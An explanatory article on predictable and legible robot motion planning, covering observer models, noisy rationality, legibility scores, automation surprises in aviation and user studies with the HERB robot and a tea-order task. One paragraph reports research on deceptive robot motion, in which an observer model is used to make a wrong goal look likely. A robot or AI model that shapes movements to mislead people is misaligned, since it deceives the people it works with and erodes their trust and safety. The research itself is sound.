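# Predictable and legible robot plans: why a robot should model how people interpret its objectives

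## How people read intentions into a robot's actions

People who work close to a robot naturally watch it, guess what it is trying to do and what it will do next, and choose their own movements based on that guess. A conventional planner looks for the actions that maximise the robot's objective, also called its reward function. Predictable and legible planning, an area of human-robot interaction research, adds an observer model, which predicts what a person watching will conclude from each plan the robot might carry out. The robot can then take a slightly longer path if people will understand it sooner.

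On 12 September 2025, a food delivery robot and a man on a mobility scooter collided in West Hollywood, California. The man, Mark Chaney, who has cerebral palsy, had filmed the robot repeatedly swerving into his path. It then braked in front of him as he was accelerating to get round it, and he hit it. "The way that it moved just seemed really intentional," he said in Disability Scoop's *A Delivery Robot Collided With A Man With Cerebral Palsy* (2025). The operator, Serve Robotics, said that a safety system meant to predict pedestrians' intentions and yield to them had instead made the robot impede him, and that the final stop was a fail-safe response to a person close by. There is only the company's word for this, but if it is right, Chaney saw an intention to obstruct in movements produced by a system designed to yield.

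A robot and a person can misread each other at the same time. In February 2016, one of Google's self-driving cars had pulled over to the kerb in Mountain View to turn right, and found sandbags in its path. It waited, then angled back towards the middle of the lane at about 2 mph and touched the side of a bus doing 15 mph. According to Waymo's *Scenes from the streets* (2016), the software had predicted that the bus would yield, and the bus driver presumably assumed that the car would stay put. In response, the company taught its cars that buses and other large vehicles yield less often. This helps the car predict what the driver will do, but it doesn't help the driver predict what a car standing at the kerb will do, which is the half of the problem that legible planning tries to solve.

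### Automation surprises

Aviation researchers encountered this problem decades before robots were used on pavements. *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (Rushby) defines an automation surprise as a case where an automated system behaves differently from what its operator expects. *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) lists questions that pilots ask when this happens, including "What is it doing now?" and "How did I get into this mode?" Woods and Sarter trace the surprise to an earlier mismatch between what the crew thinks the system will do and what its settings will make it do. They found that the risk is highest when the system acts without an immediately preceding instruction, the crew's understanding of it is incomplete, and it gives weak feedback about what it will do next.

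The crash of Asiana Airlines flight 214 at San Francisco in July 2013 had all of these. *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214*, the report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes an aircraft that was too high on its approach. The pilot flying selected an autopilot mode to descend faster, but the aircraft was below the altitude set in the autopilot, so the system began to climb. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers to idle. This put the autothrottle, which had been regulating speed, into a "hold" mode in which it does not control airspeed. None of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed the change. The airspeed fell, and at about 200 feet they saw that they were slow and low. They began to abort the landing only below 100 feet, when the aircraft could no longer climb away. Three passengers died.

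According to UPI's *NTSB* (2013), the pilot believed the autothrottle was "always working", even in hold, although two colleagues from his training class recalled an instructor warning them that it would not re-engage by itself. He told investigators he was "astonished" that it had not kept the speed up, and FlightGlobal reported that other Boeing 777 and 787 pilots had shared the misunderstanding. The false belief was one of several causes. The NTSB put the crew's handling of the descent and poor monitoring of airspeed first, and listed the system's complexity and inadequate documentation as contributing factors.

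Most automation surprises end harmlessly. In *Understanding Automation Surprise*, Trippe and Mauro (2015) searched a year of incident reports from American airline crews and found 558 that mentioned automation, of which 234 described a surprise. In 64% of those 234, the aircraft's speed or position had changed substantially before the crew noticed anything. Crews file these reports voluntarily, so the figures can't show how often surprises happen per flight. But they fit Woods and Sarter's observation that crews seldom discover their mistakes from the displays. Crews mostly notice when the aircraft does something odd, which may leave too little time to recover.

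A person beside a robot often has no display to consult and must infer its plans from its movements. It matters how early in a movement they can do this. *Generating Plans that Predict Themselves* (Fisac, Liu and colleagues, 2018) describes automation surprises as a mismatch between what a machine is planning and what a person believes it is planning, and tries to remove the mismatch through the robot's choice of actions. A robot could also announce its plans in words, but speech or text may be impractical outdoors or in a busy factory, and Fisac and colleagues point out that people draw conclusions from a robot's actions anyway.

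### From goals to actions, and from actions to goals

People infer actions from goals and goals from actions. Someone who knows that a friend wants coffee expects her to pour beans into the grinder, and someone who sees her pour the beans expects her to end up with a cup of coffee. *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) takes this example and the distinction behind it from the psychologists Gergely Csibra and György Gergely, and matches each direction of inference to a property of robot motion. Motion is predictable when it matches what an observer who knows the goal expects, and legible when an observer who does not know the goal can infer it from the motion quickly and confidently.

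Handwriting shows how predictability and legibility can differ. People writing a diary for themselves use their usual, effortless scrawl, but they write more carefully when somebody else has to read the page. A friend who opened the diary would expect the scrawl, which makes it predictable, even though the careful writing is more legible.

A robot that moves as people expect does not always make its intentions clear, though roboticists had tended to assume that it would. Dragan and Srinivasa grant that it does when only one goal could explain the motion. But when two objects sit side by side on a table, a hand moving straight towards one may, for the first part of the reach, look just like a hand moving towards the other. If the robot swings its hand wide, away from the other object, people can tell early which one it is reaching for, but nobody who knew the goal would have predicted the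 swing. Collaborators may also know the overall goal but not the order of the steps, such as which vegetable a kitchen robot will cut first. Fisac and colleagues call a plan t-predictable if people can infer the rest of it from its opening steps.

### Why people expect efficiency

Both inferences need an assumption that links goals to actions. These robotics papers use the principle of rational action: people expect an agent to reach its goal by the most efficient means the situation allows. Wagner (2018), in *12 month old infants represent probable endings of motion events*, summarises Csibra and Gergely's version as a model with three parts: a goal, an action and the constraints of the environment. An observer who knows any two of them and assumes efficiency can infer something about the third.

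One-year-olds already seem to expect a moving shape to take the short way to its goal when that way is open. In *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*, Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues (1995) showed infants an animation in which a small circle jumped over a barrier to reach a larger circle, and repeated it until the infants lost interest. Then they removed the barrier. The infants looked longer, the usual sign of surprise in such studies, when the circle still jumped than when it went straight across. They were not simply reacting to a new movement, because the straight path was the one they had never seen. Infants who had first watched the circle jump with no obstacle in its way showed no such preference.

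Csibra and Gergely (1998), in *Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations*, argue that an infant can do this from the visible obstacle and the end state alone, without attributing beliefs or desires to the circle. A person therefore need not decide whether a robot has a mind before reading a goal into its path, and Dragan and Srinivasa cite experimental work that extends the principle to robots. The looking times support the idea that people expect efficiency, but they provide little evidence of how fast an adult's surprise should grow as a robot's path gets longer, and a planner needs a rule for this.

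### Noisy rationality and a worked example

Inverse planning turns the principle into a calculation. Planning goes from a goal to efficient actions, and the observer in an inverse-planning model reasons backwards from the actions to the goal. For each goal the agent might have, the observer estimates how likely an agent with that goal would have been to act this way. The goals that make the observed actions likely become more probable. Chris Baker, Joshua Tenenbaum and Rebecca Saxe developed this account in cognitive science to describe how people understand one another, and the roboticists borrowed it.

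To say how likely an action is, the model needs a cost for every plan, a number that is higher the less efficient the plan is. Path length is the usual choice. An observer who expected perfect efficiency would give every plan except the cheapest a probability of zero, and would have no way to make sense of a robot that strayed an inch from it. Noisy rationality softens this. The agent usually takes low-cost plans, and takes costlier ones with exponentially smaller probability:

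P(plan | goal) ∝ exp(−β × cost)

Dividing each of these values by their sum over all plans that reach the goal turns them into probabilities. The rationality coefficient, β, sets how efficient the observer expects the agent to be. As β grows without limit, all the probability moves to the lowest-cost plan. As β falls to zero, every plan becomes equally likely, the observer treats the agent as indifferent to cost, and its actions carry no information about its goal. Doubling all costs has the same effect as doubling β, so a value of β means little without the units of cost.

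Suppose a hospital cart rolls down a corridor towards two doors, one on the left and one on the right. It can keep to the left wall, the middle or the right wall. Its cost function assigns 1 to the middle, which is clear of parked equipment, whichever door the cart is heading for. It assigns 2 to the wall on the same side as the cart's door and 4 to the opposite wall, which forces the cart to cross over at the end. Assume β = 1 and an observer who at first thinks both doors are equally likely.

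| Route the cart takes | Probability if it is bound for the left door | Probability if it is bound for the right door | Observer's belief in the right door afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left wall | 0.259 | 0.035 | 12% |
| Middle | 0.705 | 0.705 | 50% |
| Right wall | 0.035 | 0.259 | 88% |

The last column comes from Bayes' rule, which multiplies the prior belief in each door by the probability of the route given that door, then rescales the results so they add to one. For the right-wall route, the products are 0.5 × 0.259 for the right door and 0.5 × 0.035 for the other, which rescale to 88% and 12%. An observer who started with a 20% belief in the right door would end at 65%.

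For a cart bound for the right door, then, the middle route is predictable, because an observer who knew the destination would expect it, but it gives no information about which door the cart is heading for. The route along the right wall is less expected and far more informative. Raising β to 3 strengthens both effects. An observer who knew the destination would now give the right wall a probability of only 5%, but one who did not know it and saw the cart take that route would be 99.8% sure that the cart was heading for the right door.

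That near-certainty depends on the observer and the robot using the same cost function. If a spill covers everything but a strip along the right wall, the cart has to go that way for either door, so an observer who sees the spill learns nothing about the destination from the route. In the same way, the barrier explains the circle's jump. An observer who has not seen the spill will confidently conclude that the cart is heading for the right door, and may be wrong. Dragan and Srinivasa say that a key challenge is finding the cost function each observer expects a robot to minimise. The cart example also assumes that the observer sees the whole route. People have to judge from the beginning of a movement, and the legibility score for a reaching arm accounts for this.

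### Interaction as a game for two players

Nothing so far explains why a robot should spend effort on what an observer thinks. The argument for it appears in its most general form in Dragan (2017), in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*, which treats interaction as a game between a robot R and a human H. Both act on a shared state x, which covers the world, the robot and the person. Each has a reward function:

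r_R(x, u_R, u_H; θ_R) for the robot, and r_H(x, u_R, u_H; θ_H) for the person.

Here u_R and u_H are the two players' actions. The parameters θ specify each player's objective, such as which object a robot arm should grasp or how a driver weighs speed against safety. Each player tries to maximize its total reward over a period of time. Both players' actions appear in both reward functions, so the robot's success depends on what the person does. Neither player necessarily knows the other's θ.

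Solving such a game outright is infeasible in practice, and Dragan gives three reasons: the computation is intractable, a game between players with different objectives has many equilibria and nothing indicates which one a person is playing, and people do not make everyday decisions by solving games. Her group used approximations instead. In one of them, the person knows what the robot is going to do and picks the best response. A simulated self-driving car that planned this way would merge in front of a human driver, expecting the driver to slow down. In a user study in a driving simulator, it earned significantly more reward than a car that treated people as moving obstacles. This supports part of the argument, that a robot does better when it plans for how its actions affect what people do.

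But the driver in that model already knows the car's plan, and real drivers have to guess. Dragan therefore models the person as having a belief about θ_R and updating it after every robot action, using noisy rationality and Bayes' rule, just as the observer in the corridor updated a belief about the doors. The robot's actions change what the person believes about the robot, which changes what the person does and so how well the robot's task goes. A planner that leaves out the person's beliefs will therefore misjudge the value of its plans, which is the central argument for predictable and legible planning.

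Suppose a porter ahead of the cart opens whichever door he thinks is more likely, and a wrong guess adds 4 units of waiting to the cart's cost. If the cart is heading for the right-hand door and takes the middle of the corridor, the porter has to guess at random, and the expected cost is 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3. If it keeps to the right wall, he opens the right-hand door and the cost is 2. The detour is better only because it lowers the expected cost; being understood has no separate value in the cart's plan. If a wrong guess added less than 2 units, the middle route would be better, and with no porter in the corridor the detour would have no benefit.

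Dragan writes that a robot would ideally discover such detours by itself, by maximising its ordinary objective with a good enough model of the person. She reports that, as of 2017, her group's planners mostly rewarded the robot directly for actions that lead people to correct conclusions, because planning through a person's changing beliefs adds to an already heavy computation. This shortcut makes the problem tractable, but the designer must decide how much efficiency to give up for a correct inference. Dragan also questions whether a helpful robot should take its own θ_R as given, when the person it serves is the one who knows what θ_R should be, which is the starting point of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL).

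## A robot arm reaching for one of two objects

A robot arm starts to reach for one of two bottles that stand close together on a table. A person on the other side wants to pick up the other bottle, and would like to know which one that is before the arm gets there. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, gave planners two scores to compute for any path the arm might follow, one for predictability and one for legibility. Three months later, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, added a method for finding paths with a high legibility score, and their 2014 article combines the two pieces of work. This mathematics directly rewards early, correct guesses and does not include the person's own actions.

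### Scoring a path

Both scores start from a cost function C, which stands for whatever the observer expects the robot to keep low. The predictability score of a path is

predictability(path) = exp(−C[path])

so it lies between 0 and 1 and is highest for the cheapest path. The exponential is the noisy rationality of the corridor example. Dragan, in *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, her doctoral thesis, gives a reason for choosing it: if a designer knows only the average cost that the observer expects, the exponential form is the one that assumes least about everything else. She folds the rationality coefficient into C.

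The legibility score takes more work, because an observer who is still guessing has only the first part of the path to go on. Call the starting position S, the hand's current position Q and a possible goal G. By Bayes' rule,

P(G | S→Q) ∝ P(S→Q | G) × P(G)

where P(G) is the observer's prior belief in that goal. To find P(S→Q | G), imagine every path the hand could take from S to G, each with its own probability. Some of these paths begin with the stretch the observer has just watched, and their share of the total probability is the number needed.

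Costs add up along a path, so the probability of a whole path splits into a factor for the observed stretch and a factor for whatever follows. The trouble is that infinitely many continuations could follow, and summing over all of them is too slow for an arm with many joints. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore use Laplace's method, which replaces the sum with a constant multiple of the value for the cheapest continuation. If V_G(Q) is the cost of the cheapest path from Q to G, the result is

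P(G | S→Q) ∝ exp(−[C(S→Q) + V_G(Q) − V_G(S)]) × P(G)

The term in square brackets is the effort the hand would have wasted if it were going to G. It equals the effort used so far, plus the least effort still needed to reach G, minus the effort of going directly to G from the start. A goal becomes less probable when the movement so far would have been a wasteful way of reaching it.

Suppose the hand starts at (0, 0), the target bottle is at (1, 3), and the other bottle is at (−1, 3). The cost is path length, and the observer initially considers both bottles equally likely to be the target. Path length isn't a quadratic cost, so the constants in Laplace's method don't cancel exactly and the formula is only approximate here. A direct reach to either bottle is 3.16 units long.

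If the hand moves straight towards the right-hand bottle, it is at (1/3, 1) after a third of the way. This adds no distance if the right-hand bottle is the target. If the left-hand bottle is the target, the hand has travelled 1.05 units and has at least 2.40 to go, for a total at least 0.30 longer than a direct reach. Rescaling exp(0) and exp(−0.30) to sum to 1 gives probabilities of 0.57 for the right-hand bottle and 0.43 for the left-hand one, so the observer can guess the target only slightly better than chance.

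Suppose the hand instead goes through (1, 1) and then straight to the right-hand bottle. This detour adds 0.25 to the shortest route to that bottle, but would add 1.08 to the shortest route to the left-hand one. At (1, 1), the right-hand bottle therefore has a probability of about 0.70, and the whole path is only 8% longer than the straight one. At constant speed, the hand reaches (1, 1) 41% of the way through the movement, so it is fairer to compare the paths at the one-third mark, where the probability of the right-hand bottle is 0.65 on the bent path and 0.57 on the straight one. An observer who already knew the goal would think the bent path about 0.78 times as likely as the straight one.

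The detour makes both bottles worse explanations of the movement. It helps only because it makes the left-hand one worse by more.

The legibility score averages the probability of the true goal, G*, over the whole movement:

legibility(path) = ∫ P(G* | S→path(t)) f(t) dt ÷ ∫ f(t) dt

The weighting function f makes early moments count for more. A common choice is f(t) = T − t, where T is the duration of the movement, so the first instant has the most weight and the last has none. With this weighting and constant speed, the straight path in the example scores 0.59 and the bent one 0.64. No path could score 1 here, since even when the hand arrives at the right-hand bottle, the formula gives that bottle a probability of only 0.88, because the hand could still go on to the other one at a cost of 2.

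*Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) still uses the same weighted average to measure legibility. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) extends the idea to an arm that shares control with its user and moves to show which object it has inferred the user wants.

### Exaggeration that nobody programmed

A planner can use the score to compare paths, but it also has to find good ones. Dragan and Srinivasa use gradient ascent for this. The planner starts with the most efficient path, represented as a series of points. It computes which direction to move each point to raise the legibility score fastest, shifts the points slightly in those directions, and repeats with the new path.

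With two goals, the push on each point combines a part that reduces the remaining cost to the true goal and a part that increases the remaining cost to the wrong one. At the point (1/3, 1) on the straight path, a step of length 1 towards the right-hand bottle goes 0.32 to the right and 0.95 forwards. A step of length 1 directly away from the left-hand bottle goes 0.55 to the right and 0.83 backwards. When the two steps are added, the forward and backward movements nearly cancel, leaving 0.87 to the right and 0.12 forwards, so the point shifts almost straight sideways.

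The push is strongest where the observer is most undecided, and f strengthens it further near the beginning of the path. The endpoints stay fixed. Each update spreads a shift at one point along the rest of the path, so the path bows smoothly without a kink. After enough updates, the hand swings out to the right and then curves in to the bottle.

Animators call this exaggeration, one of the twelve principles of Disney animation. Other roboticists had already written such principles into their robots' movements by hand. This planner has no rule about exaggerating, and the swing follows from the observer model and the score. In a second example, from her thesis, Dragan also let the planner adjust the robot's fingers. It closed the hand more than necessary when reaching for the smaller of two objects and opened it wider than necessary for the larger. A hand-written rule to swing wide probably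 wouldn't produce both behaviors.

The robot exaggerates its motion more when the two objects are closer together, because the straight path is then more ambiguous. It also exaggerates more when both objects are close to the hand, since it could then easily switch targets and the observer has less reason to be sure which one it is reaching for. If the designer gives more weight to the first moments of the motion, the path bulges nearer the start.

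A legible path can pass close to obstacles. If an obstacle stands on the side away from the other object, the optimiser moves the hand closer to it than an observer would expect, because moving to that side helps show which object the robot is reaching for. Gradient ascent can also settle on a path that no small change improves, even though a better one exists, and the result depends on the starting path. For the simplest cost functions, V has a formula and the method runs in real time even on an arm with seven joints, but when the cost includes obstacles, the planner has to approximate V for every candidate goal.

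### Why the score needs a limit

Gradient ascent can keep raising a path's legibility score while making the path arbitrarily unpredictable. Dragan and Srinivasa used half the squared speed, added up over the movement, as the cost in their calculations, which leads an observer to expect a straight line at constant speed. They proved that, with two goals, the gradient pushes every point on the path in the direction from the wrong goal to the right one and doesn't fade to zero at any finite distance.

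In the bottle example, if the observer assumes that any remaining reach takes one unit of time, this cost function gives odds of e^(2x) in favour of the right-hand bottle, where x is the hand's distance to the right of the centre line. The observer's belief in the right-hand bottle is 88% when x is 1, 98% when it is 2 and 99.8% when it is 3. Moving further right always makes the observer slightly more certain, even past the edge of the table.

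A real observer would not keep growing more confident. Someone who saw the robot's hand move past the end of the table would probably think that the robot was broken or reaching for something else. The formula excludes these possibilities because it divides all the probability among the goals on its list. The result depends only on how much worse the path is for reaching the left-hand bottle than the right-hand one, however absurd the path is for reaching either.

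Dragan calls the missing possibility the "something else" hypothesis. To show its effect, the example below again uses path length as the cost and assumes that the observer initially gives the hypothesis a 2% chance and each bottle 49%. It also assumes that the hypothesis explains any movement as well as a bottle explains a perfectly direct reach. Each row of the table gives the figures for when the hand reaches the point named in the first column.

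| Point the path goes through | Extra length of the whole path | Belief in the true goal, two goals only | Belief in the true goal, with "something else" | Belief in "something else" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1/3, 1), the straight path | 0% | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.02 |
| (1, 1) | 8% | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.04 |
| (2, 1) | 41% | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.11 |
| (3, 1) | 89% | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.37 |
| (10, 1) | 509% | 0.88 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

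With only two possible goals, a wider swing always increases the observer's belief in the true one, although if the cost is path length, that belief levels off at 0.88. With a third possibility, the belief rises until the swing is moderately wide, then falls sharply. The 2% initial probability given to the third possibility is an invented figure, and an observer who started with a higher one would stop believing that the arm was reaching for either bottle at a smaller swing.

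Dragan and Srinivasa capped the path's cost instead of building this suspicion into their observer model. The optimiser looks for the most legible path among those with C[path] ≤ cap. They call this set a trust region because it is where they are prepared to trust the observer model. (The papers write the cap as β, but it is unrelated to the rationality coefficient.) Once a path reaches the cap, the optimiser can change its shape but can't increase its cost. This has the same effect as subtracting a penalty for unpredictability from the legibility score. In the bottle example, a cap of 4.5 on path length would permit a turn at (2, 1) and rule out one at (3, 1).

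Capping the cost indirectly limits how likely the observer is to think the robot is doing "something else". Dragan acknowledges in the thesis that this only approximates a proper calculation of the observer's suspicion, and that even the proper calculation would need a number that someone has to tune or learn. The right cap also depends on the scene, since a swing that looks reasonable when two bottles are close together may look bizarre when they are a metre apart.

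### An object in the middle

Exaggeration works by moving the hand away from the wrong goal, so it doesn't help when there are wrong goals on both sides. Suppose the robot's goal is a third bottle at (0, 3), between the other two, and we again use path length and equal priors. When the hand has moved straight ahead to (0, 1), the middle bottle has a probability of 0.35, barely more than its prior of one in three. If the hand goes to (1, 1) instead, the middle bottle's probability falls to 0.32 and the right-hand bottle's rises to 0.47. Swinging left does the same for the left-hand bottle. The straight path is therefore both the most predictable and the most legible path to the middle bottle, though it is still not very legible.

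In more crowded scenes, more objects are in this position, and the thesis concludes that legible planning then has little advantage over predictable planning. The planner can at least use the score to detect this before the arm moves. If it has to clear the whole table, it could also use the score to choose the order in which the arm takes the bottles, since taking the outer two first leaves no doubt about the third. Where motion can't make the robot's goal clear, *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) recommends that the robot explicitly yield or ask for clarification.

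### Did people expect what the model expected?

To find out whether real observers behaved like the imaginary one described so far, Dragan and colleagues recruited 432 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They made slowed-down videos of three characters, each reaching for one of two objects that were close together. The characters were a dot on a screen, a two-armed mobile robot called HERB, and a human actor whose head was out of frame so that viewers couldn't use the actor's gaze as a clue.

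For each character, the researchers designed two paths by hand, one with the higher predictability score and the other with the higher legibility score. The differences were modest for HERB, whose predictable path scored 0.54 for predictability and 0.63 for legibility, while its legible path scored 0.42 and 0.67.

In the part of the experiment that tested legibility, each participant watched a single video and stopped it as soon as they knew which object the character was reaching for. A wrong answer earned 0 points, and a right one earned more the earlier it came. Participants averaged 6.75 points with the legible paths and 5.73 with the predictable ones, while guessing at random moments would have averaged 2.5. The difference between the two types of path was statistically significant (p = 0.019), but the effect was small, with the type of path accounting for about 2% of the variation in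 scores.

The advantage was weaker for the human actor than for the dot or HERB. People who watched the actor take the exaggerated path usually guessed right, but they waited longer before answering. Dragan and Srinivasa suspect that people have such firm expectations of human movement that even a slight oddity makes them hesitate. If so, the path of a person or a very humanlike robot would need a tighter cap.

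The other part tested predictability. Participants saw a character in its starting position and knew its goal. They imagined the path it would take, drew it, then watched the videos and rated from 1 to 7 how well each one matched what they had imagined. On average they rated the predictable path 0.8 points higher, again a small effect. The result was clear for the dot. Dragan and Srinivasa also count the result for the human actor as a success, although the p-value they report for it, 0.28, would normally mean no reliable difference. It may be a misprint for 0.028.

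The prediction failed for HERB. People found the supposedly legible path at least as close to their expectations as the supposedly predictable one, because they didn't all expect the same motion. When asked to draw it, some had drawn a straight line, and others had drawn something much like the legible path. The researchers then asked five more people, none with a technical background, how they thought HERB would reach for the bottle, and got five different answers. Two expected the hand to come in from the right, one because the hand looked big enough to knock over the other object and one because a robot would be more careful than a person. A third expected HERB to move one joint at a time, a fourth expected it to grasp the bottle from above, and the last expected it to push against the other object for support.

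These are sensible answers from people who have never seen the machine move. Each person assumes efficiency, as the theory predicts, but they disagree about what is efficient for a body like HERB's, so no single C could have matched all five. This is a more serious problem for the predictability score than the small effects are, because that score depends only on C. The legibility score also depends on C, yet HERB's legible path was still easier to read. Perhaps a hand that moves away from one object and towards another is informative under many ideas of efficiency.

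A robot could try to learn what each person expects of it, or people could get to know the robot. In her thesis, Dragan tried the second remedy. She showed 16 people HERB making a predictable reach in a different scene, then asked which of the two original paths better matched their expectations. This time 70% chose the predictable one. She reports the result as significantly better than chance, but if each person made one choice, 11 or more of the 16 would choose the predictable path by luck about one time in ten.

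Getting used to a robot also carries a risk. In another small experiment, Dragan asked 16 people to stand as close to HERB as they could while still feeling confident that the arm wouldn't hit them. After watching examples of how it moved, they stood about 7 inches closer on average, and half of them were now closer than was safe. The increase in over-trust fell just short of statistical significance, and Dragan cautiously concludes from it that less predictable motion might sometimes be safer because it keeps people at a distance.

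Later work has supported the main finding about legibility. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) cites several studies, including these, in which legible motion conveyed a robot's intent better, and notes that such motion is typically exaggerated.

### Testing the cap

The first study compared pairs of paths designed by hand. For the second, Dragan and Srinivasa used the optimiser to generate paths for the dot with two goals. They capped the squared-speed cost at 10, 20, 40, 80, 160 or 320 to produce six paths, and included the predictable path as a seventh. They recruited 320 people, again through Mechanical Turk, and got usable answers from 297. Each person watched one 28-second video and stopped it when they felt sure of the goal.

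The researchers expected legibility to rise with the cap and then fall, and the results supported the first part of this prediction. Every path with a cap of 20 or more was significantly more legible than the predictable one, and a cap of 40 gave the highest average score. The choice of path accounted for about 20% of the variation in scores, a much larger effect than in the first study. This may be because the optimiser's paths were more exaggerated than the hand-designed ones, and because people have little room to disagree about which path is efficient for a dot on a screen.

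Above a cap of 40, the scores stopped rising but didn't fall significantly. Their distribution, however, suggested that the most extreme path confused some people. At a cap of 320, nearly everyone stopped the video to answer either almost at once, when the dot set off to one side, or at the end, when it was arriving at the goal. Because participants chose when to answer, the scores didn't capture how they interpreted the middle of the movement.

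So the researchers ran a follow-up with 90 people in which everyone guessed at the same point. Each person saw the first half of one path, either the predictable one or the one with a cap of 40 or 320. They then guessed the goal, rated their confidence from 1 to 7, and rated how strongly they believed the dot was heading for neither goal. Confidence, with confident wrong answers counted as negative, was highest at 40. (The paper gives a p-value of 0.45 for the comparison between 40 and 320, but the test statistic beside it implies roughly 0.02, so this too looks like a misprint.) Belief in "neither" was far stronger at 320 than at 40 (p < 0.001), so some viewers had considered a possibility that the observer model leaves out.

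This is good evidence that too much exaggeration backfires, but weaker evidence of where the limit lies. The follow-up tested only one cap above 40, so the decline could begin anywhere between 40 and 320. The units are also specific to one cost function in one simple scene, so the number 40 can't be applied to a real arm in a kitchen. Newer planners also have a similar setting to choose. According to *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (2026), Legibility Diffuser, a recent system that generates legible motion with a neural network, depends on hand-tuned weights.

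### Hiding the goal

The same mathematics can also be used to hide a robot's goal. In *Deceptive Robot Motion*, Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa (2015) used an observer model to plan movements that do this, for instance by making the wrong goal look likely. In the thesis, Dragan reports that 12 people who played a game against a robot that moved this way trusted it less afterwards, although five of them thought the misleading movement was accidental. An accurate observer model makes a robot better at shaping what people believe, but whether those beliefs are true depends on the objective the designer gives the planner. A designer can also use the same model to check whether an ordinary, efficient reach is likely to mislead someone.

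## A robot and a person filling tea orders

Someone working alongside a robot has their own task, unlike the people who stopped videos to guess where an arm was reaching. An early guess helps them only if they can start that task sooner. *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (Dragan, Bauman and colleagues, 2015) tested this in a mock coffee shop, where 18 people filled tea orders with a two-armed robot. The robot fetched a cup, and the person gathered the ingredients that went with its colour.

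### Three ways of reaching for a cup

Each round had four orders and four cups of different colours, two in a front row and two in a back row. Participants knew that the robot would take the front pair first. They had to guess the cup for the first and third orders, and could work out the second and fourth by elimination. The front cups were far enough apart that a direct reach showed which one the robot would take. The back cups were further from the robot and closer together, so a direct reach was more ambiguous and the third order was the main test.

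Everyone did a practice round and then three more, one with each kind of motion. The predictable path minimised the squared-speed cost, and the legible path maximised the legibility score. The third kind, functional motion, only has to reach the goal without hitting anything, which is all most motion planners are designed to do. The planner in this study grew a tree of arm positions. It repeatedly picked a random position and tried to connect it to the nearest one in the tree, until a branch reached the cup. Paths found this way tend to wander, even after shortening.

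This planner also produces a different path every time. The researchers generated a few paths and kept the one with the lowest legibility score, because they wanted to study cases where functional motion happens to mislead. The results therefore show how badly functional motion can perform, which may be much worse than its usual performance. This choice doesn't affect the comparison between predictable and legible motion.

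### Quicker guesses, but not quicker tea

Coordination time was the time from the robot's first movement until the person named the right cup or reached for the right ingredients. On the third order, it was 33% shorter with legible motion than with predictable motion (p = 0.01), and 17 of 18 participants were quicker with legible motion. Coordination took far longer with functional motion than with either of the others. On the first order, where the cups were well apart, legible motion had no advantage over predictable motion.

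Much of the gain had disappeared by the time people finished the task. Total task time, which ended when the last ingredient touched the tray, was lower on average with legible motion than with predictable motion, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.27). In the videos, some people identified the cup early but then hesitated over the ingredients and looked back at the arm to check.

The evidence may be stronger than that p-value implies. Fifteen of the 18 people finished sooner with legible motion than with predictable motion, and a split that uneven would happen by chance less than once in a hundred times. The degrees of freedom that Dragan and colleagues report (2 and 51) suggest that their test didn't compare each person's times across the types of motion. If so, differences in speed between people could have hidden a small but consistent time saving.

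Even a real saving of the person's time wouldn't have got the tea out sooner, because the robot took longer over its part and the order still had to wait for the cup. The researchers also made every reach last equally long by moving the hand faster along the longer, legible path, so the experiment left out the most obvious drawback of a detour, the extra time it takes.

A third planned measure was the time during which both partners were moving, because people were expected to wait until the functional motion had finished. They didn't wait, and they finished before the robot, so this concurrent motion time was just the time they spent on the ingredients and added no information. Some leaned away from the arm, but the main complaint about functional motion was that it was hard to coordinate with. One woman who had guessed late called out "Wait for me!" as she hurried to catch up.

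Participants rated functional motion lowest on every scale, including trust, safety and fluency. Legible motion tended to score higher than predictable motion, especially on fluency, but none of those differences was significant, and the two scored the same on safety. When participants had to choose among the three types of motion on speed, ease and preference, legible motion did significantly better than predictable motion, and 12 of the 18 preferred it overall. One participant said it was "almost like the robot was pointing at the cup".

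People also attributed intentions to the functional motion, although its twists came from random sampling. They thought the robot was searching, was playing, or had "tricked" them, and a couple rated this motion the most intelligent of the three.

### Remembering an expectation

The questionnaire also asked people how well each reach matched what they would have expected, given the cup. They tended to rate the legible path higher, even though the predictable path was the efficient one and the practice round had used only predictable motion. Some called the legible path natural, direct or even efficient, and some described the predictable hand as "going towards the other cup initially", although it had not.

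Dragan and colleagues call this rationalisation. A motion that made the work easy came to seem like the motion people had expected all along. They cite a correlation of 0.91 between the ratings for predictability and legibility, but the ratings of the legible path are better evidence. The correlation includes the functional rounds, which scored badly on both measures, so it would probably be high even without rationalisation.

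If the effect comes from having to guess the goal, it should disappear when people don't have to guess. In an online follow-up, people imagined the robot's reach before choosing between two videos, and about 70% of the choices went to the predictable path. This may be the same 16-person experiment that Dragan reports in her thesis. The follow-up's p-value, 0.0251, is exactly what 22 choices out of 32 would give, so each person probably chose twice. That would make the result stronger than it looks in the thesis, though two choices by one person aren't independent.

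The follow-up is consistent with the explanation but doesn't prove it. It also used videos instead of a real robot and a forced choice instead of ratings, and it had people form an expectation before they saw the answer. Any of these changes could have affected the result. In the first video study, people who already knew the goal found HERB's legible path at least as close to their expectations as the predictable one, so a need to guess can't be the only cause. A designer who asks people after a shared task whether the robot moved as they expected may partly be measuring how well the task went. Asking them beforehand what they expect is safer.

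### Sharing the controls

In *Legible Shared Autonomy*, the user partly controls the robot arm. They know which object they want, but not whether the robot has worked it out. If they can't tell, they have to keep steering.

A legibility score for a whole path is of little use here, because the user may push the stick at any moment. The researchers therefore score one movement at a time, and the robot picks the movement with the highest value of

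λ × [log P(movement | inferred goal) − log P(movement | closest rival goal)] − distance left to the inferred goal

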